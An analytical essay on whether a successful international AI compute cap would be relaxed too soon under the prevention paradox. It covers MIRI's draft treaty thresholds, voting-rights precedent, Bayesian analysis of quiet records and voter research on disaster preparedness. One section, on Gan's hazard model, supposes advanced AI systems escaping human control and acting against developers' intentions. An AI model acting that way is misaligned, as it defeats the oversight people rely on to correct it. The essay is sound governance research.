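# The prevention paradox and political pressure to raise a successful AI compute cap

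## Compute caps and the prevention paradox

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Supporters want an international cap because they fear that a sufficiently powerful model could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and because outsiders can measure computing power. The prevention paradox might undermine such a cap after it had worked. A measure that prevents a disaster leaves no disaster to point to, so people may later conclude that they never needed the measure and relax it. Meanwhile, the drawbacks of keeping the cap would be visible to everyone.

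No international cap on AI training is in force as of December 2026, and nobody has tried one. Most of the evidence on whether governments would raise a successful cap too soon therefore has to come from the history of other safeguards that people kept or dropped after a period without harm.

### Training compute and the danger point

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a one followed by twenty-four zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much.

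A cap on training compute limits the danger from AI indirectly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until someone can build it safely, has drafted a treaty centred on such a cap. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the treaty would ideally restrict what models can do. But nobody learns what a model can do until after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. A developer who means to obey is therefore unlikely to exceed the cap by accident, and outside inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure.

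A compute cap is imprecise because it limits compute as a proxy for the capabilities people fear. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but better data and algorithms can produce a more capable model with less. Post-training, the further training developers do after the main run, also adds capability, as does the compute a model uses while answering a question. Researchers understand both of these less well than the main run, and they have not yet settled every detail of how to count compute.

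The danger point is the amount of training compute at which a model first becomes able to cause a catastrophe. A cap prevents the catastrophe only if it is set below that point, and nobody knows where the point lies. Scaling laws are measured relationships between the compute in a model's main training run and its error when it predicts text it has not seen. Companies use them to forecast from small experiments how well a large model will do. MIRI gives two reasons why these laws will not locate the danger point. First, an error score alone does not show what a model can do, and working out which scores correspond to which real-world abilities is notoriously hard. Second, the laws assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both are improving fast. MIRI's team thinks that solid predictions might become possible if a halt had frozen both. Until then, the laws support little more than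 the general claim that models become more capable as their training compute grows.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would hold off artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the safety problems are solved, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, even on a model that already exists. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and inspectors could pause them. Smaller runs would need no permission. The two higher figures are therefore caps, while 10^22 is a reporting threshold, above which duties begin.

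The draft's reference chip, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. MIRI calculates that sixteen of them would need 730 days to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP (16 chips × 10^15 operations × 63 million seconds). They would reach the reporting threshold in about a week, and a thousand chips would reach the cap in under twelve days. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

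The proposed cap is small by the industry's standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and they class such models as near the frontier rather than at it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP each, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The cap is less than a tenth of the compute used to train any of those models.

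MIRI's team set the cap so low mostly because of what it didn't know. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing is to brake. The team also suspected that existing models were already close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and it seemed plausible that AI could carry out frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. The team also imagined that an agreement would take effect a year or two after it wrote. Training methods would keep improving in the meantime, so a 10^24 model trained then would be more capable than one trained earlier.

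There are also reasons to set the cap higher. A cluster of 100,000 chips is easier to notice than one of 1,000, so a higher cap would be easier to police, and too low a cap would sacrifice a huge amount of value. The reporting threshold had to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake. MIRI calls the resulting numbers a current best guess, and accepts that choosing 10^24 means betting that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement.

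A cap this low would look odd to the public. People could keep using models built before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's team did not think the frontier models of its day were dangerous in the relevant sense. Critics could therefore point from the start to dozens of models that had exceeded the cap without disaster. The team answers that it wants a margin because it does not know how far beyond those models the danger begins. That seems fair, but it means that some increase in the cap might be harmless, and nobody could say in advance how large an increase would be safe.

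Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's later summary still describes it as a draft and outlines a series of smaller steps the American and Chinese governments might take toward it. The drafters expect the thresholds to change over time, so reviewing whether to raise the cap would be routine under the treaty.

### The prevention paradox and its neighbours

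In its popular sense, the prevention paradox is the mistake of concluding that a danger was small because little harm occurred, when preventive measures kept the harm small. Some writers call it the preparedness paradox. Both terms came into wide use during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people questioned the restrictions because the forecast wave of illness had not arrived. The public-health researcher Simon Chapman wrote in an essay from a Sydney University Press collection that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens". To see that success, an observer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the measure (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe.

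The phrase originally described how a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced it in 1981 and developed it in 1985. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day, for example, would have got home safely without it. The paradox arises because a large group at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk. Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome. In his figures, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per thousand births, but they had 78 percent of the births and therefore about half of the cases. Mothers of 40 and over had a risk many times higher, but 13 percent of the cases. Doctors who concentrated on the older mothers would miss most of the cases, while a measure that reached everyone would require something of many people who were never going to be affected.

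Rose's paradox can arise even when nobody is mistaken. A driver who knows the statistics on seat belts still gains very little from wearing one on any single trip. The popular paradox, by contrast, would disappear if people could see what would have happened without the precaution. A cap on AI training would fit Rose's pattern badly, because the catastrophe its supporters fear would strike everyone together, so no large group would have been fine anyway. But both paradoxes weaken the motivation for prevention. Rose observed that preventive medicine earns few grateful patients because its success is a non-event.

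A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that fails because people act on it. An epidemiologist predicts that hospitals will overflow, the public stays at home, and the hospitals cope. This is a prevention paradox only if people misunderstand why the forecast failed. Whether a compute cap can defeat a warning about AI depends on how the warning is worded. A cap could defeat a flat forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain year. But if the warning is that a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute could cause a catastrophe, a cap that holds leaves the warning untested, because nobody trains such a model.

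Observers can also make the opposite error and credit a safeguard that does nothing. If the danger never existed, or something else dealt with it, the years after the safeguard's adoption will be quiet anyway, and its defenders will have the same evidence as defenders of a safeguard that works. Supporters of a compute cap could claim after every uneventful year that the cap had worked, and no uneventful year could count against that claim. Anyone who invokes the prevention paradox to defend a measure therefore needs to give further evidence that it works, because the same argument could be made for a useless one.

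### Shelby County v. Holder

An American dispute over voting rights involved both errors. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbade certain states and counties to change any voting rule without permission from federal authorities, a procedure called preclearance. A formula selected places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where registration or turnout had been below 50 percent in 1964. Congress meant preclearance to last five years but extended it in 1970, 1975 and 1982, and in 2006 for another twenty-five years, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. Shelby County, Alabama, then sued, and in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the US Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, which left preclearance with nowhere to apply.

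Neither side disputed the improvement. Black voter registration in Mississippi rose from 6.7 percent in 1965 to 76.1 percent in 2004, when it was 3.8 points above the white rate. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 percent of proposed voting changes in the first decade of preclearance and to 0.16 percent in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, took these figures as a reason to stop. He avoided the simple version of the prevention mistake by giving the Act most of the credit, writing that "There is no doubt that these improvements are in large part because of" it. But he argued that current needs must justify the law's heavy current burdens, and that a formula based on data some forty years old could not justify treating some states differently from others. The law's defenders replied that the covered places behaved well because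 preclearance deterred them. Roberts answered that this theory would make preclearance "effectively immune from scrutiny", since even a clean record could always be attributed to deterrence. He was warning against crediting a useless safeguard with the absence of harm.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, saw the same figures as a reason to keep preclearance. She argued that the statute could be hard to renew whether it worked or not. If it worked, evidence of discrimination would dwindle and opponents would argue that Congress had no grounds to renew it, while failure would leave plenty of evidence but little reason to renew. She wrote that dropping preclearance while it was still stopping discriminatory changes was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet."

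Ginsburg had to show that local authorities were still attempting to discriminate while preclearance was in force, and the system's own files gave her evidence. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department blocked over 700 changes to voting rules that it judged discriminatory, and Congress had evidence that local authorities had altered or withdrawn more than 800 others. She also pointed out that the department had raised more objections from 1982 to 2004 (626) than from 1965 to 1982 (490), but the later period was longer and the rate was about the same in both, at 28 or 29 a year. The rate later fell, with only 76 objections between 2000 and 2012, a figure that *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White 2025) takes from earlier legal scholarship. Still, the files went some way to meet Roberts's demand for scrutiny, because an official could read each proposed rule and judge what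 it would have done.

The ruling also created a rare test. It ended federal preclearance in some places, while the rest of the country, which had never had it, served as a comparison. Komisarchik and White compared changes in participation in the formerly covered counties with changes elsewhere. States did alter their voter-identification laws, and Texas announced within a day that a law suspended under federal review would take effect. Yet the gap between Black and white participation hardly moved in their data, which ran to 2020. Morris and Miller, in *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. They used nearly a billion voter records from 2008 to 2022, matched the formerly covered counties with similar ones that had not been under preclearance, and found that the racial turnout gap grew twice as fast in the formerly covered counties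 between 2012 and 2022. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, estimates that by 2022 the gap between white and Black turnout in those regions was about 5 percentage points wider than it would have been with the Act in full force. The studies cover different years and use different comparison counties, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Researchers with a comparison group and extensive records have not agreed on how much the safeguard was still doing. A worldwide compute cap would give them less evidence. Inspectors might keep records of the training runs they refused, but researchers can read a refused voting rule and estimate its likely effect, whereas they cannot examine a model that was never trained. No region would be training without limits to serve as the comparison. Congress could also correct a mistake by writing a new formula after 2013, while supporters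 of a cap fear a harm that nobody could repair.

### The argument for premature raising

Suppose governments have agreed on a cap that is below the danger point. The argument that they would raise it too soon then has four premises.

1. A correctly placed cap leaves no visible benefit, because the catastrophe that it prevents does not happen.
2. Its costs are plain.
3. Voters and officials respond to what they see.
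4. The procedures for revising the cap let their pressure through.

Therefore the cap drifts above the level that the evidence supports.

A higher cap does not by itself prove that the prevention paradox is at work, because governments may have raised it after new tests revealed a wider margin of safety, which is what a review is for. An unchanged cap does not disprove it either, since better training methods yield more capability from the same compute and so raise the cap in effect. The argument also depends on the danger point existing and lying above the cap. If there were no danger, the same political pressure would be a healthy correction, and the people who resisted it would be making the mistake that Roberts described.

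A cap's benefits might become visible. Researchers testing permitted models could find dangerous abilities emerging just under the line, or an illegal run above it could cause a limited but widely noticed accident. Either would provide the kind of evidence that Ginsburg drew from the blocked voting changes. The evidence would have to concern the danger itself, because proof that developers still wanted to train larger models would show only that the cap was binding, as its opponents would readily point out.

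Some losses from a cap could be as hard to see as its benefits. Chip makers and AI developers would know what they had lost, and Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets, as well as the loss of beneficial AI abilities and of America's technological lead. But a patient would not know about a drug that a stronger model might have helped someone discover. Existing models would remain available, and MIRI's proposal leaves room for exemptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so ordinary users might notice little. In that case, demand for a higher cap would come mainly from a few well-organised interests. They might still get one, but through lobbying more than public opinion.

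The premise about voters and officials fails if they reward harms avoided, keep a safeguard because they trust the experts who recommend it, or remain afraid regardless of the recent record. It also fails if they stop paying attention, since a policy that nobody thinks about tends to stay in place. Political scientists can measure how much people respond to what is visible, at least for more ordinary disasters.

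Revision procedures could help resist this pressure. A treaty might require unanimity or positive evidence of safety for any increase, so a government that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade others that did not. But a procedure that made every change difficult would also obstruct reductions, which governments might need just to keep the permitted level of capability constant. The cap could then stay the same for years while the danger it allowed increased.

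## What a quiet record shows about a cap

The argument's first premise is that a correctly placed cap leaves no visible benefit. Governments reviewing such a cap after several years without an AI catastrophe would want to know whether they had needed it and how risky it would be to raise it. A quiet record doesn't help answer the first question, but it clearly bears on the second.

### Why a needed cap and a needless one look alike

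Evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it was more likely to turn up under that hypothesis. Under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, an observer multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how many times more likely the evidence was under the first than under the second.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and every developer obeys it. A worried official believes that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could cause a catastrophe, while a sceptical colleague believes that no amount of compute is dangerous. If the official is right, nothing happens because nobody trains at 10^27 FLOP, and if the colleague is right, nothing would happen anyway. A quiet record is certain in both cases, so it is not evidence for either view over the other. Someone who started at 50:50 between them should still be at 50:50 after fifty quiet years.

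*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a woman who fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which gives her little or no evidence about whether the pond contains smaller ones. A compute cap similarly keeps dangers that begin above it out of the record, so the quiet years support neither the sceptics nor the cap's defenders.

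The result depends on what "quiet" covers. If a danger just above the cap would usually give some warning below it, a record without any warnings counts somewhat in the sceptic's favour. To learn more, governments would need other evidence, such as near misses, models of the harm avoided or a comparison with places that took no precautions.

### The risk of raising the cap

A quiet record gives evidence about the amounts of compute that developers have used. If they have trained models at 10^26 FLOP, and any resulting harm would have appeared by now, then the danger point is not at or below 10^26. The relative probabilities of the possible danger points above 10^26 stay the same, but they have to be rescaled to sum to 1.

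Let F(x) be the probability, judged before anyone sees the record, that the danger point lies at or below x. Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior. The cap is C, and someone proposes to raise it to C′. Before the quiet record, the probability that the danger point lay between C and C′ was F(C′) − F(C). The record removes every possibility at or below C, which leaves a total probability of 1 − F(C). Dividing by that total makes the remaining possibilities add up to one again, so the risk of the increase is:

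(F(C′) − F(C)) / (1 − F(C))

Suppose the prior gives the danger point an equal chance of falling in each of the five tenfold steps between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, or 20 percent per step. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and do not estimate where the danger point is. F(C) is 20 percent for the cap at 10^26, and F(C′) is 40 percent for a proposed increase to 10^27, so the formula gives (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

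Before the record, going straight to 10^27 carried a 40 percent chance of reaching the danger point, and now the chance is 25 percent. But that improvement comes only from the step from 10^25 to 10^26, which is already over. The risk of the step that governments are considering, from 10^26 to 10^27, has risen from 20 percent to 25 percent, because the danger point must lie somewhere in the range and there are fewer places left for it.

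Doubling the cap to 2 × 10^26 would carry a smaller risk, about 7.5 percent on the same prior. But a series of small increases ending at 10^27 would carry the same 25 percent total risk as a single jump, unless governments learned something along the way that made them stop.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who can learn in this way. They distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes from time passing at a fixed scale. Their regulator faces a firm that may know more than it reveals and may not care enough about harm to others. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an "adaptive speed limit", a ceiling on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator resets as information arrives. Under certain conditions, it is also the only rule with this guarantee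 that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon. But the proof is for a regulator who updates correctly and cares only about society's welfare, so it doesn't cover the governments in the argument about premature raising, which misread the record or yield to people who do.

### How the starting belief changes the answer

In the example, each quiet step makes the next one more dangerous because the prior spreads the danger evenly over a limited range. Other priors give different results.

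Suppose someone thinks the danger point is probably close. They assign a 50 percent chance to the step from 10^25 to 10^26, then 20, 9, 4 and 2 percent to the steps after it, and keep 15 percent for the danger lying higher still or not existing. After a quiet record at 10^26, the next step has a risk of 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent. That is twice what they gave that step at the outset, but lower than the 50 percent risk of the step the world has just survived. On this prior, each step survived is followed by a less risky one.

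A third prior puts 50 percent on there being no danger at any scale and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over the same five steps. A quiet record at 10^26 raises the probability of no danger from 50 to 56 percent, and also raises the risk of the step to 10^27 from 10 to 11 percent. Both rise because the record rules out one of the five steps, and its 10 percent is divided among the remaining possibilities in proportion to their prior probabilities.

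The table gives the risk of each tenfold step, assuming that all earlier steps were quiet and that any harm would have shown up at once.

| Step (FLOP) | Even spread | Danger probably close | Even odds of no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 25% | 40% | 11% |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 50% | 19% | 14% |
| 10^29 to 10^30 | 100% | 12% | 17% |

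The reasoning that "it has been fine so far, so a little more should be fine" is sound for people who expected trouble early, but not for people who think a danger must exist somewhere below a known limit. Nobody has measurements that would show which prior is right, so the record alone cannot settle a disagreement between two reasonable officials about the next step.

Under any of these priors, further quiet years at 10^26 add no evidence if a dangerous model causes harm without delay. Once developers have trained at 10^26, there is no more to learn from that scale, so a review after ten years would have the same evidence about 10^27 as a review after one.

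### Which scale the record has tested

In the formula, C is the highest compute that developers have used without harm, which need not equal the cap. Under MIRI's draft, C would be above the cap from the start, because developers have already trained models with more than ten times the proposed limit. If nothing else had changed, the formula would therefore give zero risk for raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25.

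But training methods keep improving, so the danger point, measured in FLOP, falls. Suppose that better methods let developers do with 10^26 FLOP what used to take 10^27. In the example with the even spread, a cap that stayed at 10^26 would then carry the same 25 percent risk as an increase to 10^27 under the old methods. A quiet record therefore becomes less reassuring as methods improve, even if it was set at a high level of compute. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, and if the restrictions worked, the danger point would fall more slowly.

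### When harm comes late

The calculations so far assume that harm would have appeared by now. Economists who study climate tipping points have examined cases where it might not have. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system shifts abruptly and cannot easily return, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet begins an unstoppable collapse.

In Lemoine and Traeger's model (*Watch Your Step*, 2014), a policymaker does not know where the tipping threshold lies and learns about it by observing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping lowers the best level of peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Liski and Salanié (*Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, 2026) place this work in a tradition that assumes instant learning. In that tradition, if the world passes a level and nothing happens, the planner concludes with certainty that the threshold lies higher and cuts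 off the lower part of the prior, as in the formula above. They argue that the assumption of instant learning fits most real cases badly. Warming may already have doomed the Greenland ice sheet, and nobody would know yet.

Liski and Salanié compare the situation to skating on thin ice. The ice cracks first and breaks later, and in between the skater may still turn back. In their model the planner sees only the break, which follows the crack after a random delay. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far. This probability falls as time passes without a catastrophe and rises when the planner tries a new level.

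Their formula applies directly to the example with the even spread. Suppose that developers reached 10^26 FLOP all at once, and that a catastrophe, once triggered, arrives after a delay that averages five years and has the same chance of ending in each month it lasts. After t quiet years, the probability of having seen no catastrophe is 0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−t/5). The first term covers the cases in which the danger point lies above 10^26, and the second covers the cases in which developers have crossed it but the catastrophe has not yet arrived. The legacy is the second term divided by the total.

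| Quiet years at 10^26 | Danger point already crossed | Raising to 10^27 would cross it | Total risk at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 17% | 21% | 38% |
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 31% |
| 10 | 3% | 24% | 27% |
| No delay, or a very long wait | 0% | 25% | 25% |

With delays, quiet years do carry information. A government would have much better reason to believe that 10^26 was safe after ten quiet years than after one. But waiting never brings the total risk below 25 percent, and the risk that the increase itself would add rises slowly over the years.

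The timing of the last increase matters as well as the level. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, compare two paths to the same current level. On one, most of the rise happened long ago and the level has hardly changed since, so survival is good evidence that the tipping point is still ahead. On the other, the rise is recent and survival provides almost no information. A review held a year after an increase would be close to the second case. If governments treated the quiet year as proof that the increase was safe and raised the cap again, they could go far past the danger point before anything went wrong.

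Liski and Salanié simplify by assuming a constant monthly chance of harm, which makes the problem tractable. Harm might instead become possible only under some condition, for example once companies have given a model control of enough important systems. Early years without harm would then be nearly worthless as evidence, however many there were.

Liski and Salanié find that a suspicion that it is already too late can also justify taking either more risk or less. If cutting back would do little to limit the damage, a planner with a larger legacy should take more risk, because the benefits may not last. If cutting back would limit the damage, the planner should cut back at first and may expand again once quiet years have reduced the legacy. An opponent of a compute cap who argued that dangerous models probably exist already would need to show that withdrawing them would not help.

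### Danger from staying put and danger from moving up

A threshold is only one way to picture the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company whose most advanced systems might escape human control, and uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model in existence. It builds up month by month, because a model in use for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

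A quiet period under an unchanged cap is evidence about the state hazard at the permitted level. Suppose an observer gives even odds to a state hazard of 1 percent a month and to no hazard at all. At 1 percent a month, the chance of a full year without catastrophe is about 89 percent, so one quiet year lowers the observer's probability that the hazard exists only from 50 to 47 percent. The chance of a quiet decade is about 30 percent, so a quiet decade would lower that probability to 23 percent. A long quiet record is therefore evidence that permitted models are safe to keep using. It is not evidence about the step hazard of the next model, because nobody has taken that step.

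Time under a cap can still make the next step safer if researchers use it well. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model. In his scenario, which relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, researchers must halve the final model's hazard nearly six times to bring it under a monthly ceiling. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all the company's computing power devoted to safety. If research during a capped decade halved the hazard of the step from 10^26 to 10^27 in the earlier example, the risk would fall from 25 to about 13 percent. But Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. A government might have good reason to raise a cap after ten quiet years, but only if the research had succeeded, and the quiet years would not show whether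 it had.

### Records that nobody survives to read

Supporters of a cap often fear human extinction, which creates an unusual problem with the evidence. Extinction would leave nobody to review the record, so any review will find that it has not happened.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that a count of past disasters systematically understates the frequency of natural disasters that can destroy observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, because observers can find only histories that allowed them to exist. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors would typically find eruptions in only one period out of eleven, because histories with more eruptions tend to have no survivors. The true chance would be 5.5 times the rate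 in the survivors' records.

Thomas accepts this calculation but thinks it leaves something out. Survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because a long history without extinction is much more likely if they are. This lowers the estimate by as much as the selection effect raises it, so the survivors' estimate ends up close to the frequency they observed. He also imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on events on Earth. The Martian could have discovered that a volcano had wiped out humanity, and a human could not have. Yet both know the same facts about Earth's history, and it is hard to see why they should draw different conclusions. Thomas argues that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence.

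For a compute cap, the dispute matters mostly for state hazard. If passing a threshold causes certain and immediate extinction, people alive after training at 10^26 FLOP can deduce that they have not passed it, and the formula holds. If a model instead creates a small chance of extinction each month, defenders of the anthropic shadow might refuse to lower their estimate from 50 to 23 percent after a quiet decade, arguing that survivors would have seen one whatever the risk. By Thomas's reasoning they can lower it, and the Martian comparison seems a good reason to side with him. The problem would not arise for the many AI catastrophes that would leave survivors.

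But Thomas's argument doesn't help anyone who wants to learn about the next increase in the cap before making it. Survival is evidence only about what the world has tried. If an increase led to extinction, the evidence against it would come too late to use.

### Mueller's objection

The American political scientist John Mueller thinks that forecasts of AI catastrophe are framed so that they cannot be proved wrong. He argued this in an essay published during a burst of public alarm about AI in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces that alarm partly to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and had estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

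Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares such estimates with a century of failed prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Because he had been so certain, Morgenthau lost credibility as the years passed. Mueller finds today's forecasters more cagey. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, they "will be free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right."

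A single decade is a weak test of a forecast of 10 percent, but it does provide some evidence. Suppose that no cap exists, and that an observer thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10 percent per decade or that there is no risk. A quiet decade has a 90 percent chance under the first view and is certain under the second, so after one quiet decade the probability of the 10 percent view falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47 percent. The forecasters could not fairly say the decade had proved them right, since it counts slightly against them, and the change is too small for their critics to claim much from it. It would take eleven quiet decades to bring the 10 percent view below 25 percent, and twenty-one to bring it below 10 percent.

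A quiet record is stronger evidence against bolder forecasts. If a forecast of a 90 percent chance of catastrophe started with even odds of being right, one quiet decade would lower that to about 9 percent. A forecaster who was certain of catastrophe, as Morgenthau nearly was, would be wrong. Mueller's examples are mostly of this bolder kind, so their failure gives little reason to dismiss a forecast of 10 percent. A long list of failures could still be evidence against a whole group of forecasters. If they had made ten independent, well-judged forecasts of 10 percent each, there would be only a 35 percent chance of ten quiet outcomes.

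Mueller's history is also ambiguous in the same way as a quiet record under a cap. He takes the absence of nuclear war as a sign that the international system was stable, and he quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint helped prevent nuclear war, the failed prophecies do not show that the danger was small.

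With a working cap, a quiet decade would leave the observer's confidence in the forecast at 50 percent instead of lowering it to 47. The 10 percent forecast describes a world without the cap, and under the cap the decade would be quiet whether or not the forecast was correct. A cap that only halved the risk would leave the observer's confidence at about 49 percent. This gives critics an advantage even if they are wrong. If the 10 percent forecast is exactly correct, people who called the danger imaginary will appear vindicated nine times out of ten if governments do nothing, and every time if governments impose a cap that works.

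## Do voters and officials reward prevention?

A government could fully understand why no disaster has happened under a cap and still raise the cap too soon, because keeping it might win no votes. The argument's third premise is that voters and officials respond to what they see, and the closest evidence on this comes from natural disasters. Governments can spend money before a flood, on levees and training, or afterwards, on aid to victims, and researchers can check which kind of spending wins votes.

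### Relief and preparedness in American elections

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They used federal records of the place and purpose of each payment to sort disaster programmes into relief and preparedness. Relief was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They took figures for disaster damage in each county from a separate database.

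Flood-prone counties may vote differently from others for reasons unrelated to disaster spending, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing in each election. They also adjusted for recent damage and the county's previous vote. They tested whether the president's party did better where spending had risen in the three years before the election.

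Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness saved much more than it cost. When a county's preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1 percent higher, its disaster damage was about 0.105 percent lower. Nationally, 1 percent more preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and avoided about $49.4 million of damage, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single election cycle. Levees and similar projects last for years, so Healy and Malhotra estimated the total saving at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and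 wear. That figure is an average, and an additional dollar would probably save less if governments had already built the most urgent projects. Even so, the federal government was spending about $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

These results seem to fit the prevention paradox, but invisibility may be only part of the explanation. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, although anyone could see the cleared streets. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was probably not that a later president got the credit. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Healy and Malhotra could not measure news coverage, which might matter a great deal. A compute cap would do badly with voters on either explanation, because its benefit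 is invisible and it pays nobody.

Gasper and Reeves (2011) examined elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded much more strongly to what officials did about it.

A large disaster can also create support for prevention, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 percent of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure passed easily even in Los Angeles, which would gain little directly. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the drop is still steep.

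Healy and Malhotra found one hint that a government can win credit for prevention by publicising it. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the president's party was 1.9 points more favourable in those communities than elsewhere, although other differences between the communities might explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage.

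### What voters say they want

Election results cannot show whether voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, but it would be a large change from federal spending between 1985 and 2010, when about thirty times as much went to relief as to preparedness.

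Information about the benefits of preparedness somewhat increased support for funding it. One randomly chosen group, which first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average of a group that had read nothing of the kind. When Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, cutting its cost from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from about 6.3 to 6.8 on a ten-point scale.

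People who had suffered disaster losses, or whose county had, were not clearly keener on preparedness than anyone else. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of a cap, because it suggests that support for prevention may last even when people experience no harm. The surge of interest after Katrina suggests otherwise, but a disaster that dominates the national news may affect opinion differently from a local one.

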